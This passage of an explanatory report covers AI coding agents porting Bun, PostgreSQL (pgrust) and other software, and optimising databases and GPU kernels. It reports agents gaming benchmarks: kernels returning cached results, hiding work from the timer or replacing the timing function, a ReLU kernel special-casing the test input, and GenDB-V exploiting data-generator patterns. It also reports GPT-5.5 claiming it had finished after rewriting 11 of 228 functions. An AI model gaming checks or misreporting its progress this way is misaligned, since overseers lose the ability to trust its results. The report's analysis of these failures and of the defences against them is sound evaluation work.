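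GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. Engineer's Codex reports Toub's own figures of about $120,000 in model usage and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two. These figures suggest a very large reduction in time, but nobody can calculate the percentage saved without knowing the size of that team and the reviewers' hours.

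In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when another program included it directly. Including it directly was still optional. The runtime mostly coordinates other services, so its port is weaker evidence about low-level programming than Bun's port, where memory was the main difficulty.

### What a port proves

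A successful port shows that agents can reproduce a large program's tested behaviour in another language, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have designed the program. For example, an agent porting PostgreSQL's BRIN index could copy the placeholder that protects a summary from simultaneous insertions without having to notice the race condition that made it necessary. Noticing that race originally took a reviewer and many versions of the patch. Engineer's Codex makes a similar distinction between rewrites, where the old program serves as the specification, and new products, whose requirements people often settle by trial and error.

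Agents can also miss behaviour in the old program that nobody wrote down or tested, as human developers do. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced its basic command-line tools with Rust versions from the uutils project. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a security audit found 113 issues in them, and Ubuntu's publisher disclosed 44 vulnerabilities. The faults were in the logic, such as how the tools handled file paths and permissions, and none involved memory safety.

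For example, the Rust version of `kill`, a command that stops programs, treated `kill -1` as an instruction to stop every process the user could stop, so a typing error could end them all. Such code compiles without errors, and a test suite would catch the bug only if it included that incomplete command. Several other bugs were races in which an attacker could replace a file after a tool checked it but before the tool used it. Ordinary tests rarely produce that timing.

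Some porting tools now check for such gaps before the new program replaces the old one. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an extension for Claude Code that extracts rules from the old program, asks a person to approve the plan, and runs both versions on identical inputs. It then adds unusual cases and plants defects in the new code to see whether the tests catch them. If it had planted a change to Bun's limit on file names, the tests would still have passed, and the team would have learned that it had no test for that limit.

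Passing tests is also weak evidence that people can maintain the result. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's Rust. Sumner read much of the Bun port alongside the original, checked that the reviewing agents caught differences, and argues that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust because the structure is the same. This is a reasonable argument for the existing team, but the shared structure also means that much of the Rust is written in a Zig style. In July 2026, about 4% of the code was inside `unsafe` blocks. Sumner expects this share to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more typical Rust style, though Bun will always need some `unsafe` code to call its C and C++ libraries.

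The port also doesn't prove that Bun had to leave Zig. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, responded in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner had started out by taking on problems too early, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering", although Kelley considered this a healthy way to learn. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, and notes that its other users don't have the same bugs. Before the port, Bun's team had planned to prevent these bugs with stricter rules for its Zig code. Sumner thought those rules would be more awkward than Rust's and guarantee less, but nobody tried both plans to compare them.

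The hardest programs to port may be old business and government systems. A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's C and C++ with Rust. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months.

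Bun's agents exceeded that goal, working at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month. But Bun had more than a million automatic checks, and the engineer in charge had written its first version. Many old systems have few tests, and the people who understood them have left. A team porting one may first have to spend months finding out what the program does and which of its oddities other systems depend on.

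## Building and rewriting databases

A database engine can return the right answer to every test query and still lose data or run far too slowly. Suppose the invoicing company records a $200 payment from Northgate Bakery. The engine must then include the payment in the bakery's total. Once the engine confirms the payment, it must keep the record even if the machine loses power a moment later (durability). If two clerks work at once, it must stop their changes from interfering with each other (isolation). It must also find the payment almost as quickly among ten million others as among a thousand.

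An ordinary database test runs a few statements on a small table and compares the result with a stored answer, so it can catch a wrong answer if someone thinks of the right query. In SQL, the language of database queries, joining NULL (a missing value) to text or comparing it with a number should normally give NULL. But a commenter on *building sqlite with a small swarm*, a post about AI agents building a copy of the database engine SQLite, reported that in the copy, joining NULL to "hello" gave "NULLhello" and comparing NULL with 5 crashed the program. The copy had 282 unit tests. Running the same two queries in SQLite and comparing the results would have exposed both faults.

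Isolation faults appear only when transactions, groups of changes that must succeed or fail together, overlap in time. Suppose the invoicing system must always have at least one administrator, and its only two give up the role at the same moment. Each transaction checks the number of administrators, finds two, and removes a different one, leaving none. At PostgreSQL's strictest isolation setting, the result must be one that the transactions could have produced by running one at a time, so the engine has to stop one of them.

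PostgreSQL has separate isolation tests that run such steps in fixed orders, but they cover only the orders someone thought to test. According to *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, the testing company Jepsen found in 2020 that PostgreSQL 12.3 could break this guarantee. The developers fixed the fault within weeks.

### Index lookups and full scans

In 2026 the blogger KatanaQuant reported that a model-written Rust version of SQLite took about 20,000 times as long as SQLite to look up rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row. SQLite keeps each ordinary table sorted by an internal row number, and a column declared `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` is another name for that number. The Rust version returned the right rows, but it did not treat such a column as the row number, so it read the whole table for every lookup.

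A table of a million rows, stored 100 to a page, fills 10,000 pages. An index with a fan-out of 100 is a tree in which each page points to 100 pages below it. The top page narrows the search to 10,000 rows, the next page narrows it to 100, and the third page holds the row. (In PostgreSQL the third page holds a pointer to the row, so the engine needs one more read.) An index lookup therefore takes about three page reads, while a full scan takes 10,000. If each read takes a microsecond, the lookup takes 3 microseconds and the scan takes 10 milliseconds.

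In this example, the scan reads about 3,300 times as many pages, so a 20,000-fold gap would require a larger table or more waste elsewhere in the program.

A test with 50 rows can't reveal that a lookup scans the whole table instead of using an index, because the table fits on one page and both methods read it once. A team can catch the fault by counting page reads, or by timing the same lookup on 100,000 rows and then on a million. The scan takes ten times as long on the larger table, while the indexed lookup barely slows down. An agent can write either test in minutes if the team tells it that lookups must stay fast as the table grows. When a query needs half the table, though, a scan is usually faster than an index because it reads the pages in order.

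### Losing a confirmed payment in a power cut

When the bakery's payment arrives, the engine adds a record to its log and tells the customer that the payment has gone through. An agent could write this in two ways:

```text
Unsafe:  write(record), then reply "committed"
Safe:    write(record), then fsync(), then reply "committed"
```

The `write` call usually just copies the record into the operating system's memory, and the system may take several seconds to put it on disk. If the power fails before then, the bakery has a receipt for a payment that the database has lost. The `fsync` call makes the engine wait until the disk has stored the record.

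Both versions pass every test that leaves the power on. Even a test that kills the database program can miss the fault, because the operating system still has the record in memory and writes it to disk later. The unsafe version is also faster in benchmarks. If `fsync` takes a millisecond, a program that sends one payment at a time can record at most 1,000 a second with the safe version, and many more with the unsafe one. An agent told to make the engine faster can therefore do so by removing the call.

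Crash injection can test for this. A test program sends payments to an engine running on a virtual machine or a simulated disk, and records each payment the engine confirms. At a random moment, it stops the machine and discards everything that had not reached the disk. It then restarts the engine and checks that every confirmed payment is still there. An unconfirmed payment may be present or absent, but it must not be partly recorded.

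Some applications accept the loss of their last few writes in return for speed, which makes the check less obvious. RocksDB's *Verifying crash-recovery with lost buffered writes* (2022) explains the rule for this case in RocksDB, a storage engine that other programs build on. If the application made writes 1 to 4, the engine may recover 1 and 2 and lose 3 and 4. It may not recover 4 and lose 3, because an application may use the newest surviving write to decide where to resume copying data to another machine, and would then never copy write 3. The RocksDB test assumes that all writes use the same settings and that the crash does not damage data already on disk, so it leaves some failures to other tests.

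PostgreSQL's developers misunderstood `fsync` for about twenty years, until 2018. When the call failed, PostgreSQL could retry it and treat a later success as a sign that the data was safe. But Linux could mark the data as written despite the failure, so the second call succeeded without storing it. A test that only cuts the power would not have found the bug, because the disk also has to report an error at the right moment.

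A fault that appears once in 10,000 crash tests is hard to repair, because the next run may follow a different order of events. Deterministic simulation solves this by running the database engine inside a simulator that controls its clock, disk, network and task order. The simulator derives every choice from one starting number, called a seed. With seed 4127, for example, the disk might always fail on write 31 and the power at step 212. An agent can rerun that seed after each attempted repair to check whether the fault still occurs.

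FoundationDB and TigerBeetle use deterministic simulation heavily. Developers usually have to plan for it from the start, because any code that reads the real clock or starts its own threads can make two runs differ. Simulation is therefore easier to use for a new engine than for PostgreSQL, which starts a separate process for each connection. The simulated disk must also behave like a real one. If PostgreSQL's developers had built a simulator before 2018, they would probably have built their mistaken belief about `fsync` into it.

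### pgrust: four attempts to rewrite PostgreSQL

Michael Malis, who once managed very large PostgreSQL installations, and Jason Seibel are using coding agents to build pgrust, a rewrite of PostgreSQL in Rust. They expect AI to be able to add features more safely to a Rust version than to the C original. Malis describes four attempts in *Postgres in Rust*, on the blog malisper.me.

The first attempt, in April 2026, went feature by feature. Codex planned each part of the engine, and Malis reviewed the plans and read the core code closely. Malis then ran up to 20 sessions at once, each working through the failures in one of PostgreSQL's test files. An early public version of pgrust passed about 34% of the regression tests, PostgreSQL's standard suite for checking that existing features still work. The pass rate reached 96% after about four weeks of work.

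The remaining 4% led Malis to abandon this version. PostgreSQL's planner, the part that chooses how to carry out a query, has about 50,000 lines of intricate code. To list the names of users over 30, it plans a single step that reads the table, applies the age filter and picks out the names. The agents' planner used three steps for this. Functions written to handle one step in PostgreSQL would each have had to handle three, and there were dozens of differences like this one. Malis suspected there were more, still unfound, in replication and backups.

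Seibel then tried c2rust, a conventional program that translates C into Rust. Within two days Seibel had a translation of 5.3 million lines that passed every regression test and ran about as fast as PostgreSQL. But it was still essentially C, and almost all of it was `unsafe`. Agents took hours to make one function safe, because they also had to change its callers and the functions it called. Since c2rust had already reproduced the tested behaviour without AI, the agents' remaining job was to turn the translation into code that people could work on and the compiler could check.

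In the third attempt, agents rewrote the translated code one part at a time in a new codebase. The code for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, had 228 functions. GPT-5.5 rewrote 11 of them and reported that it had finished, then did the same when Malis told it to continue. A group of Claude agents, divided into writers, reviewers and fixers, then completed the job in about 30 minutes.

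That attempt failed because the translated parts did not fit together. Two C files can call each other freely, but Rust doesn't allow two separately compiled packages to depend on each other. Where two packages needed to call each other, the agents left slots in one of them for the program to fill with the other's functions when it started. The packages compiled and the work seemed nearly complete, but when Malis tried to connect everything, about 10,000 slots did not match the functions meant to fill them. Some agents had translated PostgreSQL's `Relation` type, which describes a table, as a reference to the table's data, and others as a plain number. Repairing the slots would have cost too much, and the attempt had already used $50,000 of model time.

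For the fourth attempt, Malis had the agents connect the slots early and check for mismatches throughout. This version passed the whole regression suite but was about eight times slower than PostgreSQL, which Malis blames on writing the most typical Rust possible. It cost another $50,000, and the public record of changes shows that the agents wrote it in 13 days in June.

All four attempts took two people about three months. Malis compares the cost with the hundreds of millions of dollars that PostgreSQL probably took to develop, but most of that money would have paid for design and debugging, which a port can reuse. Nobody has estimated how long the same translation would take by hand, so the time saved on pgrust is unknown.

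### What pgrust's test results cover

The regression suite has 46,066 queries. *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, also on Malis's blog, adds that pgrust passes the isolation tests and can start from the data files of an existing PostgreSQL 18.3 database. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, an outside review, finds the test result genuine. A sample of 18 test files matched PostgreSQL's originals byte for byte, and the list included all of the roughly 230 test programs.

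But pgrust's public test script ran these programs one at a time, while PostgreSQL's own script runs groups of about twenty at once. The pgrust script also switched off `fsync`, which is normal for regression tests but means that a version of pgrust that never forced anything onto the disk could get the same perfect score. The standard run left out the isolation tests, and the public repository did not rerun the tests automatically after each change.

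These gaps mattered more when Malis and Seibel began to replace large parts of the engine. Malis wrote in July that they had spent another $200,000 on a faster version with a new query executor, compiler and scheduler. A test result for the translated engine is weak evidence about parts that PostgreSQL never had.

Luu points out that the pair's tests have uncovered real bugs in PostgreSQL, which is better evidence that they test more than the public script does. One bug could make valid operations fail on SP-GiST indexes, and another could give wrong results from JSONPath, a language for searching structured documents. The tests also found several memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries for text search, an overflow in the money data type, and a fault in the encryption extension that could make later operations fail. Luu knows Malis and trusted the project before looking into it,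 but anyone can read the bug reports on PostgreSQL's mailing list.

PostgreSQL's users benefit from these reports even if nobody ever uses pgrust for real data. When two engines disagree about a query, either may be wrong, so testing a port can also reveal bugs in the original.

The latest version of pgrust still has serious limits. In October, *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) called it experimental and told users to keep the main copy of any data they can't afford to lose in standard PostgreSQL. Some large analytical queries run slowly because they don't fit in memory, and pgrust may reject a few of them to avoid running out of memory. The version released in June could not load existing PostgreSQL extensions. Malis and Seibel had ported 12 of the modules that come with PostgreSQL, but people use more than 500 extensions.

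PostgreSQL also keeps changing. Its *Release Notes* (2026) for version 18.7, released on 12 November, warn of several bugs that could corrupt indexes and tell users not to trust existing incremental backups, which store only the changes since an earlier backup. A port of version 18.3 may have inherited some of these bugs. Its developers must work out which ones apply, and this becomes harder as they replace more of the original code.

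*Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* argues that much of what makes PostgreSQL reliable lies outside its code and tests. Decades of emails explain old fixes, and experienced reviewers remember which designs failed. The paper suggests having AI search the emails for past failures and turn them into tests, particularly for timing-dependent bugs. The race condition that Linnakangas found in the BRIN index would be a good candidate. An agent could recreate it from the discussion, and the resulting test would catch the bug in both PostgreSQL and any port.

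### Speed claims and benchmarks

Malis's claims for pgrust's speed have grown quickly. In *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (August 2026), Malis reported that version 0.2 was 30% faster than PostgreSQL on transactions and 300 times as fast on ClickBench, a set of 43 analytical queries from the makers of the ClickHouse database. By October, Malis described pgrust as up to three times as fast as ClickHouse.

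The 300-fold gain must come mostly from how the database stores and processes data, not from the change of language. PostgreSQL stores each row together, so a query that sums one of 100 equally large columns has to read all 100. A database that stores each column separately reads only that one. The faster version of pgrust stores data by column, processes rows in batches and compiles queries to machine code. Engineers knew all these methods before coding agents existed, and ClickHouse is also hundreds of times faster than PostgreSQL on such queries.

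Alexey Milovidov of ClickHouse disputes the latest result. In *Remove pgrust*, he proposed deleting the entry from ClickBench, alleging that pgrust contained code written specifically for the 43 queries and reused stored results. He works on the product that pgrust is claimed to beat, so his allegations need independent checking.

On 29 October, Malis again cited the ClickBench result in *Programming at Light Speed* (2026) and presented the new engine as a general compiler for queries. The engine summed 500 million rows on one processor core in 286 milliseconds, compared with 285 for a hand-written Rust loop. This is good evidence that the engine handles simple sums well, but it doesn't answer the charge about the benchmark. Someone could test that charge by changing the columns and conditions in the 43 queries and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

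Thomas Neumann, who works on the research database Umbra, found a clearer case of code that satisfies a benchmark without doing what the benchmark was meant to measure. *GenDB-V* (2026) describes agents that write a database engine for particular hardware and queries, along with a formal proof that the engine's answers are correct. The paper reports speedups of 22 to 61.3 times over Umbra and DuckDB, another analytical database, when the agents could design both the storage and the queries.

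In *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (Database Architects, 2026), Neumann shows why ordinary query processing can't explain a 22-fold speedup over the Umbra database. The 22 queries in the TPC-H benchmark together read about 15 GB of data at the size Neumann considers, which takes about 280 milliseconds from memory that delivers 54 GB a second. Umbra finishes all the queries in 540 milliseconds. An engine 22 times as fast would take about 25 milliseconds, far less than the reading alone requires. The agents had avoided most of the reading by preparing special data structures for each query while the data loaded, such as a list of suppliers already sorted by account balance.

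A second mode left out these preparations and was roughly three times as fast, which Neumann at first thought plausible. But the agents had studied the program that generates TPC-H's data. That program numbers orders in a regular pattern, using only 8 of every 32 numbers, so the agents could use a formula to calculate each order's row. For order 33, the formula gives row 8, counting from zero. The engine could go straight to that row instead of searching for the order.

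The proof of correctness still held, because the code checked that it had found the right order and switched to a very slow search if it had not. The official data never triggered the slow search, but in a real database, deleting a single early order could move the later ones and trigger it. The proof covered the answers but not the speed, so it could not detect this problem, just as a regression test could not detect a full scan.

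Jiale Lao, who co-wrote *GenDB-V*, replied that Neumann's observations were correct and promised to stop the agents from exploiting accidental patterns in the generated data. Lao defended engines built for one customer's data and queries, which can hand anything unusual to a general engine such as Umbra or DuckDB. Lao also said that one of the agents' ideas would work on any data, which was to store all the lines of an order next to each other so that the engine could check them together. Neumann answered that a system which always needs a general engine behind it is an addition to existing databases, and objected to a title that tells people to stop building engines by hand.

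*The benchmarkpocalypse* describes Luu's similar experience with a regular expression engine, which an agent improved for a month with almost no supervision. The engine became 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard regular expression library on a broad benchmark. Luu had told the agent not to tailor the code to the benchmark, but warns that agents tend to do so unless someone adds strong safeguards. Skilled engineers used to spend a lot of time looking for such tricks, and an agent can now find them easily.

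Agents can also make code slower while trying to speed it up. In *When AI Optimizations Miss the Mark*, an engineer on QuestDB, a database for time-stamped data such as market prices, describes an AI suggestion for calculating an array's shape. It looked more sophisticated than the existing code but ran more slowly. A benchmark revealed the slowdown, but finding the tricks in *GenDB-V* required someone to read the code and know how much data the memory could deliver.

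## Writing fast GPU and CPU code

Two programs can return identical answers and differ a hundredfold in running time. An agent trying to make a program faster can easily measure its progress by timing each attempt. But it also needs a test that rejects wrong answers and a benchmark that resembles real use, and both are hard to create. Most of the evidence concerns GPU kernels for AI models, and nearly all of it measures how much faster the programs run, not how many hours engineers save. METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script is a rare exception, but everyone in it had AI, so there was no comparison group working without it.

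### Why a correct kernel can be slow

A graphics processor keeps most of its data in a large memory beside the chip, and fetching the data often takes longer than calculating with it. Suppose an AI model adds a constant to each of a billion numbers, which take up 4 GB at four bytes each, and then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. A simple program uses a separate kernel for each step. Each kernel reads 4 GB and writes 4 GB, so the program moves 16 GB. NVIDIA's B200 processor can move 8 TB a second, so this takes at least 2 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

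A fused kernel performs both operations on each number before writing the result back to memory, so it moves 8 GB of data instead of 16 and can finish in half the time. The fused and unfused versions produce the same output, so testing the output won't show which is faster.

Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, so arithmetic can take longer than moving the data. Engineers call a kernel compute-bound if arithmetic limits its speed and memory-bound if moving data does. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, gives examples of both. Generating text for one user with a small Llama model is entirely memory-bound, while serving many users at once with a model 70 times as large includes long compute-bound stretches.

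A kernel can also leave much of the processor idle. A B200 has more than a hundred separate processing units, so a kernel that splits its work into 20 pieces can use only a fraction of them. Starting each kernel also takes time. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) recall in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* that they fused a whole small model into one kernel, which ran about 50% faster than the best existing software. Kernels can also lose time waiting at fence instructions, which make a thread's memory operations take effect in a fixed order. Leaving out a necessary fence can cause a race, but in Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), a few unnecessary ones reduced a kernel's performance by over 10%.

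### How an agent searches for a faster version

The agent usually starts with a correct version written in PyTorch, a widely used library for AI models. It proposes a change, compiles the new code, compares its output with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The agent keeps the new version if it is correct and faster, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. A profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, helps the agent choose the next change. In the ReLU example, the profiler would show the processor waiting for memory, which suggests fusing the two kernels.

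Most attempts to speed up code fail. SkyPilot's *research driven agents* describes agents that tried to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The agents first read papers and competing projects, and noticed that llama.cpp's GPU code fused, or combined into one step, operations that its CPU code ran separately. In about three hours they ran more than 30 experiments and kept five changes, four of which fused operations. Text generation with one small model became 15% faster on x86 processors and 5% faster on ARM. SkyPilot sells software for running such jobs, so it has a reason to publicise this result.

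### From KernelBench to hardware limits

The first widely used test of this work was *KernelBench*, which Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab released in December 2024. Its 250 tasks are single operations, short sequences of operations that benefit from fusion, and whole models. Its main score is the share of kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, where *p* is usually 1.

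By May 2025, some AI-generated kernels were competitive with PyTorch's. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) reported a matrix multiplication at 101% of PyTorch's speed and a layer normalisation, which rescales numbers between the steps of a model, at 484%. Each kernel only had to work for one input size, and the test allowed lower precision than PyTorch used.

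PyTorch can be a weak baseline for measuring speedups. *SOLAR* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the shortest time the hardware would allow for a task. On KernelBench, PyTorch in its default mode took 4.3 times as long as this limit on single operations, 21.6 times as long on short sequences of operations and 54.6 times as long on whole models. A kernel could therefore run a whole model ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than five times as long as the hardware limit.

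NVIDIA used these limits in a benchmark of 235 problems from 124 AI models. As Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, explain, the limit is the larger of two times:

T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

One of their examples multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It moves about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 milliseconds on a B200, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so 0.06 is the limit. The score then compares a kernel's time, T_k, with this limit and with the time of an optimised PyTorch version, T_b:

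S = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the PyTorch version takes 100, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it takes 50. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how much faster their own agent's kernels were than PyTorch and how close they came to the limit.

### A search with a thousand agents

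On 11 November 2026, kernels from an Amazon system ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards. The system, described in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. It kept an archive of every correct kernel found so far for each problem. A controlling agent read the archive, chose a kernel to improve or asked for a new design, and gave each of several other agents one approach to try. Ordinary programs outside the model checked and timed the resulting kernels.

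Over 209 problems, the kernels from Amazon's system were on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimised PyTorch versions. They were at least ten times as fast on 39 problems and slower on two. *KernelArc* (2026), a system using the older Claude Opus 4.6, had already beaten NVIDIA's version on one of those two, with a score of 0.546. Its kernel calls NVIDIA's own matrix library, which also does the addition that follows. Amazon's system mostly wrote its kernels from scratch, with a median length of about 7,000 lines.

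The archive helps because a better design is often slower at first. In *KernelArc*, a search with a single agent got stuck at 0.441 after a series of rejected changes, and several agents working from different strategies got past that point. Amazon's system met a similar problem while optimizing a transformer layer, the basic building block of language models. When its kernel was 9.71 times as fast as NVIDIA's version, the controller requested a new way to compute attention, the step that relates the words in a text to one another. The first attempt was only 1.52 times as fast as NVIDIA's version.

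The next agent found that the new code was running out of registers, the processor's fastest storage, and brought its performance back to 7.10. A third agent moved the new attention code into the best kernel at the time and reached 13.97. Later kernels built on this one reached 27.36. An agent that kept only improvements would have discarded the version at 1.52, from which 93% of all the kernels for this problem descended.

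Adding agents did not automatically speed up progress. Early on, the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time because each agent reserved one while its code was still compiling on a CPU. After the team moved compilation elsewhere and made several other fixes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels an hour.

Qu and colleagues also compared the controlling agent with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to extend. Given the same amount of time, the agent did better on 35 of 38 problems, mainly because its setup produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both made the same number of attempts, it did better on only 15. Forcing agents to read reference material didn't make the final kernels faster.

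*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with scientific and AI code. Changes such as adding a tool significantly affected speedup in only two of 40 matched comparisons, although they changed token use by a factor of up to three.

People still chose which Amazon kernels to submit, approved repairs to the system and decided how many agents to assign to each problem. Nobody measured how long kernel engineers would have needed for the same problems, so the result shows that the programs ran faster but not whether the agents saved time.

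Searches like this have revived the question of whether AI models still need compilers. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes developers of TVM, a compiler for AI models, who argue that they do, because every attempt uses tokens and time, and a shared compiler saves agents from rebuilding the same tools for each kernel. Replacing a compiler's back end with an agent, as Costa and colleagues did, cost up to $15 per kernel.

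### Kernels that cheat the clock

Agents trying to reduce running time sometimes manipulate the measurement instead of making the code faster. While preparing their benchmark, Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for such tricks. Some kernels calculated the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during timed runs. Others sent the work to a second queue that the timer didn't measure, or replaced the timing function.

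In a subtler case, the agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, but its main calculation ran on a different queue and was not recorded. The first run filled the output with correct numbers and passed the check, but the timed replays did no work.

KernelBench had similar problems. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did nothing but passed because the test read their output from memory that still held the reference program's correct answer.

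NVIDIA's test program now gives every timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses, clears the processor's cache and looks for extra threads. A language model also reads each submission for tricks that these checks can't detect.

Whether tuning counts as cheating depends partly on the benchmark's rules. For about the first third of Amazon's search on the transformer layer, the kernels timed several variants of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. Ordinary software often tunes itself this way, but Qu and colleagues classed it as cheating and banned it. An agent replaced the trial runs with a fixed table of choices, which reduced speed by 6%, but the search soon recovered the loss.

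### Tests that accept wrong answers

Two correct kernels can round numbers differently, so KernelBench allows a tolerance. It uses a standard PyTorch function that compares each output *x* with the reference value *y* and accepts it if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|

For 16-bit numbers, both *a* and *r* are 0.01. The first term, the absolute tolerance, causes trouble when the right answers are small. Suppose a kernel writes only zeros:

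| Correct value | Kernel's output | Difference | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01002 |
| −0.004 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.01004 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.01006 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01001 |

Every row passes, although the kernel has calculated nothing. If the correct values were 2, −4, 6 and 1, the allowed differences would be at most 0.07 and the zeros would fail. A safer test divides the size of the whole error by the size of the whole correct answer, which gives 100% for an all-zero output at any scale.

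*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that a tensor (an array of numbers) filled with zeros passes 4 of KernelBench's first 60 problems. One of them is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The row has 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025, thousands of times smaller than the error the benchmark allows.

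Two generated kernels had passed this problem with wrong answers. One, with an apparent speedup of 283 times, wrote only 0.3% of its output. The other applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.74 times was plausible, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. Checking whether one row added up to 1 would have exposed both errors.

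The same arithmetic weakens one of the May 2025 results. Ouyang and colleagues tested their softmax kernel on rows of 65,536 entries with a tolerance of 0.01, so that check alone would probably have accepted an output of all zeros too. The kernel may well have been correct, but passing the check is little evidence that it was.

Tests can also use inputs that are too similar. KernelBench draws its random inputs from the range 0 to 1, and ReLU leaves every number in that range unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that checked for the test's input size and, if it matched, returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times. The paper's version of the benchmark adds three hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the kernel fails the −1 test.

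They also made the comparison fairer by switching on TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy. With TF32 and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On short sequences of operations, TF32 alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only a little further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations.

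These results date from May 2026. The seven models could not time their code and revise it, and the best of five answers counted. The results are therefore good evidence about writing a kernel in one go, but weak evidence about agents that search for faster code. Amazon's agents beat an optimised PyTorch version by a wide margin, though on different problems and newer hardware.

Most tests also use one input shape and one number type. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted nine typical mistakes in kernels, and a standard test passed all nine. Random tests with varied shapes caught every mistake and accepted all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar wrote the mistakes by hand, so the experiment shows what standard tests can miss but not how often models make these errors.

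One planted mistake was in a softmax kernel that works on blocks of fixed length. If a row has three numbers and the block has room for four, the kernel must fill the empty place. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. The filler must therefore be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total, but the faulty kernel used 0, which adds 1. For the row 0, 0, 0, it returns a quarter for each entry instead of a third. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so a test with that width misses the mistake.

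Number types cause a different problem. The usual 16-bit format, FP16, can't hold a value above 65,504, so a kernel can be right on ordinary inputs and overflow on large ones. The fastest kernel Amazon's system had found for one problem passed the tests on every shape but overflowed on deliberately extreme inputs. The team replaced it with a safe version that was slower than NVIDIA's, and the speedup on that problem fell from 1.62 to 0.48.

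Rejecting a fragile kernel doesn't always sacrifice speed permanently. In another Amazon search, a kernel with a speedup of 5.73 lost accuracy on some larger inputs. Repairing it reduced the speedup to 4.17, but later agents built on the repaired version and raised the speedup to 15.20.

### What a proof about a kernel covers

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean proofs to compare a kernel with its PyTorch version, which covers inputs that nobody tested. People first approve a mathematical model of the GPU and the meaning of each instruction. An ordinary program then translates the kernel into this model. Agents divide the translated kernel into segments, prove that the division preserves the kernel's meaning, and prove that the segments together compute what PyTorch computes. Lean checks every step, so an agent's mistake makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

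The theorem shows that, for every input of the declared shapes, the kernel finishes, no two threads conflict over the same memory, and the output equals PyTorch's if arithmetic is exact. In one of the paper's examples, a matrix multiplication is missing one instruction that makes threads wait for one another, but it can still pass every test because the threads usually finish in a safe order.

The proof applies to real hardware only if the model of the processor matches the real one and the Lean description of the PyTorch operation is right. An agent writes that description, and people can test and audit it before they receive any kernel. The proof doesn't cover rounding or overflow, so it could miss the faults in both of Amazon's fragile kernels. It also treats memory as unlimited, so a kernel could write outside its arrays without violating the theorem.

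LARK rejects code with asynchronous operations, in which the processor copies or multiplies data while the thread does something else. NVIDIA's newest processors depend on these operations for speed, and 72% of Amazon's kernels contain asynchronous copies, so LARK would probably reject most of them. Volta, the tool that Costa and colleagues extended, had a similar limitation at first.

Within these limits, the method works well. It rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a fault, and verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software. It could not verify the tenth, in which one thread read a value while another was writing it. The program never used that value, so the race was harmless, but LARK accepts no races. Most of the adaptations only restructured the code, but nine of the ten kernels also had a change that slightly altered their behaviour, such as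 treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit.

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

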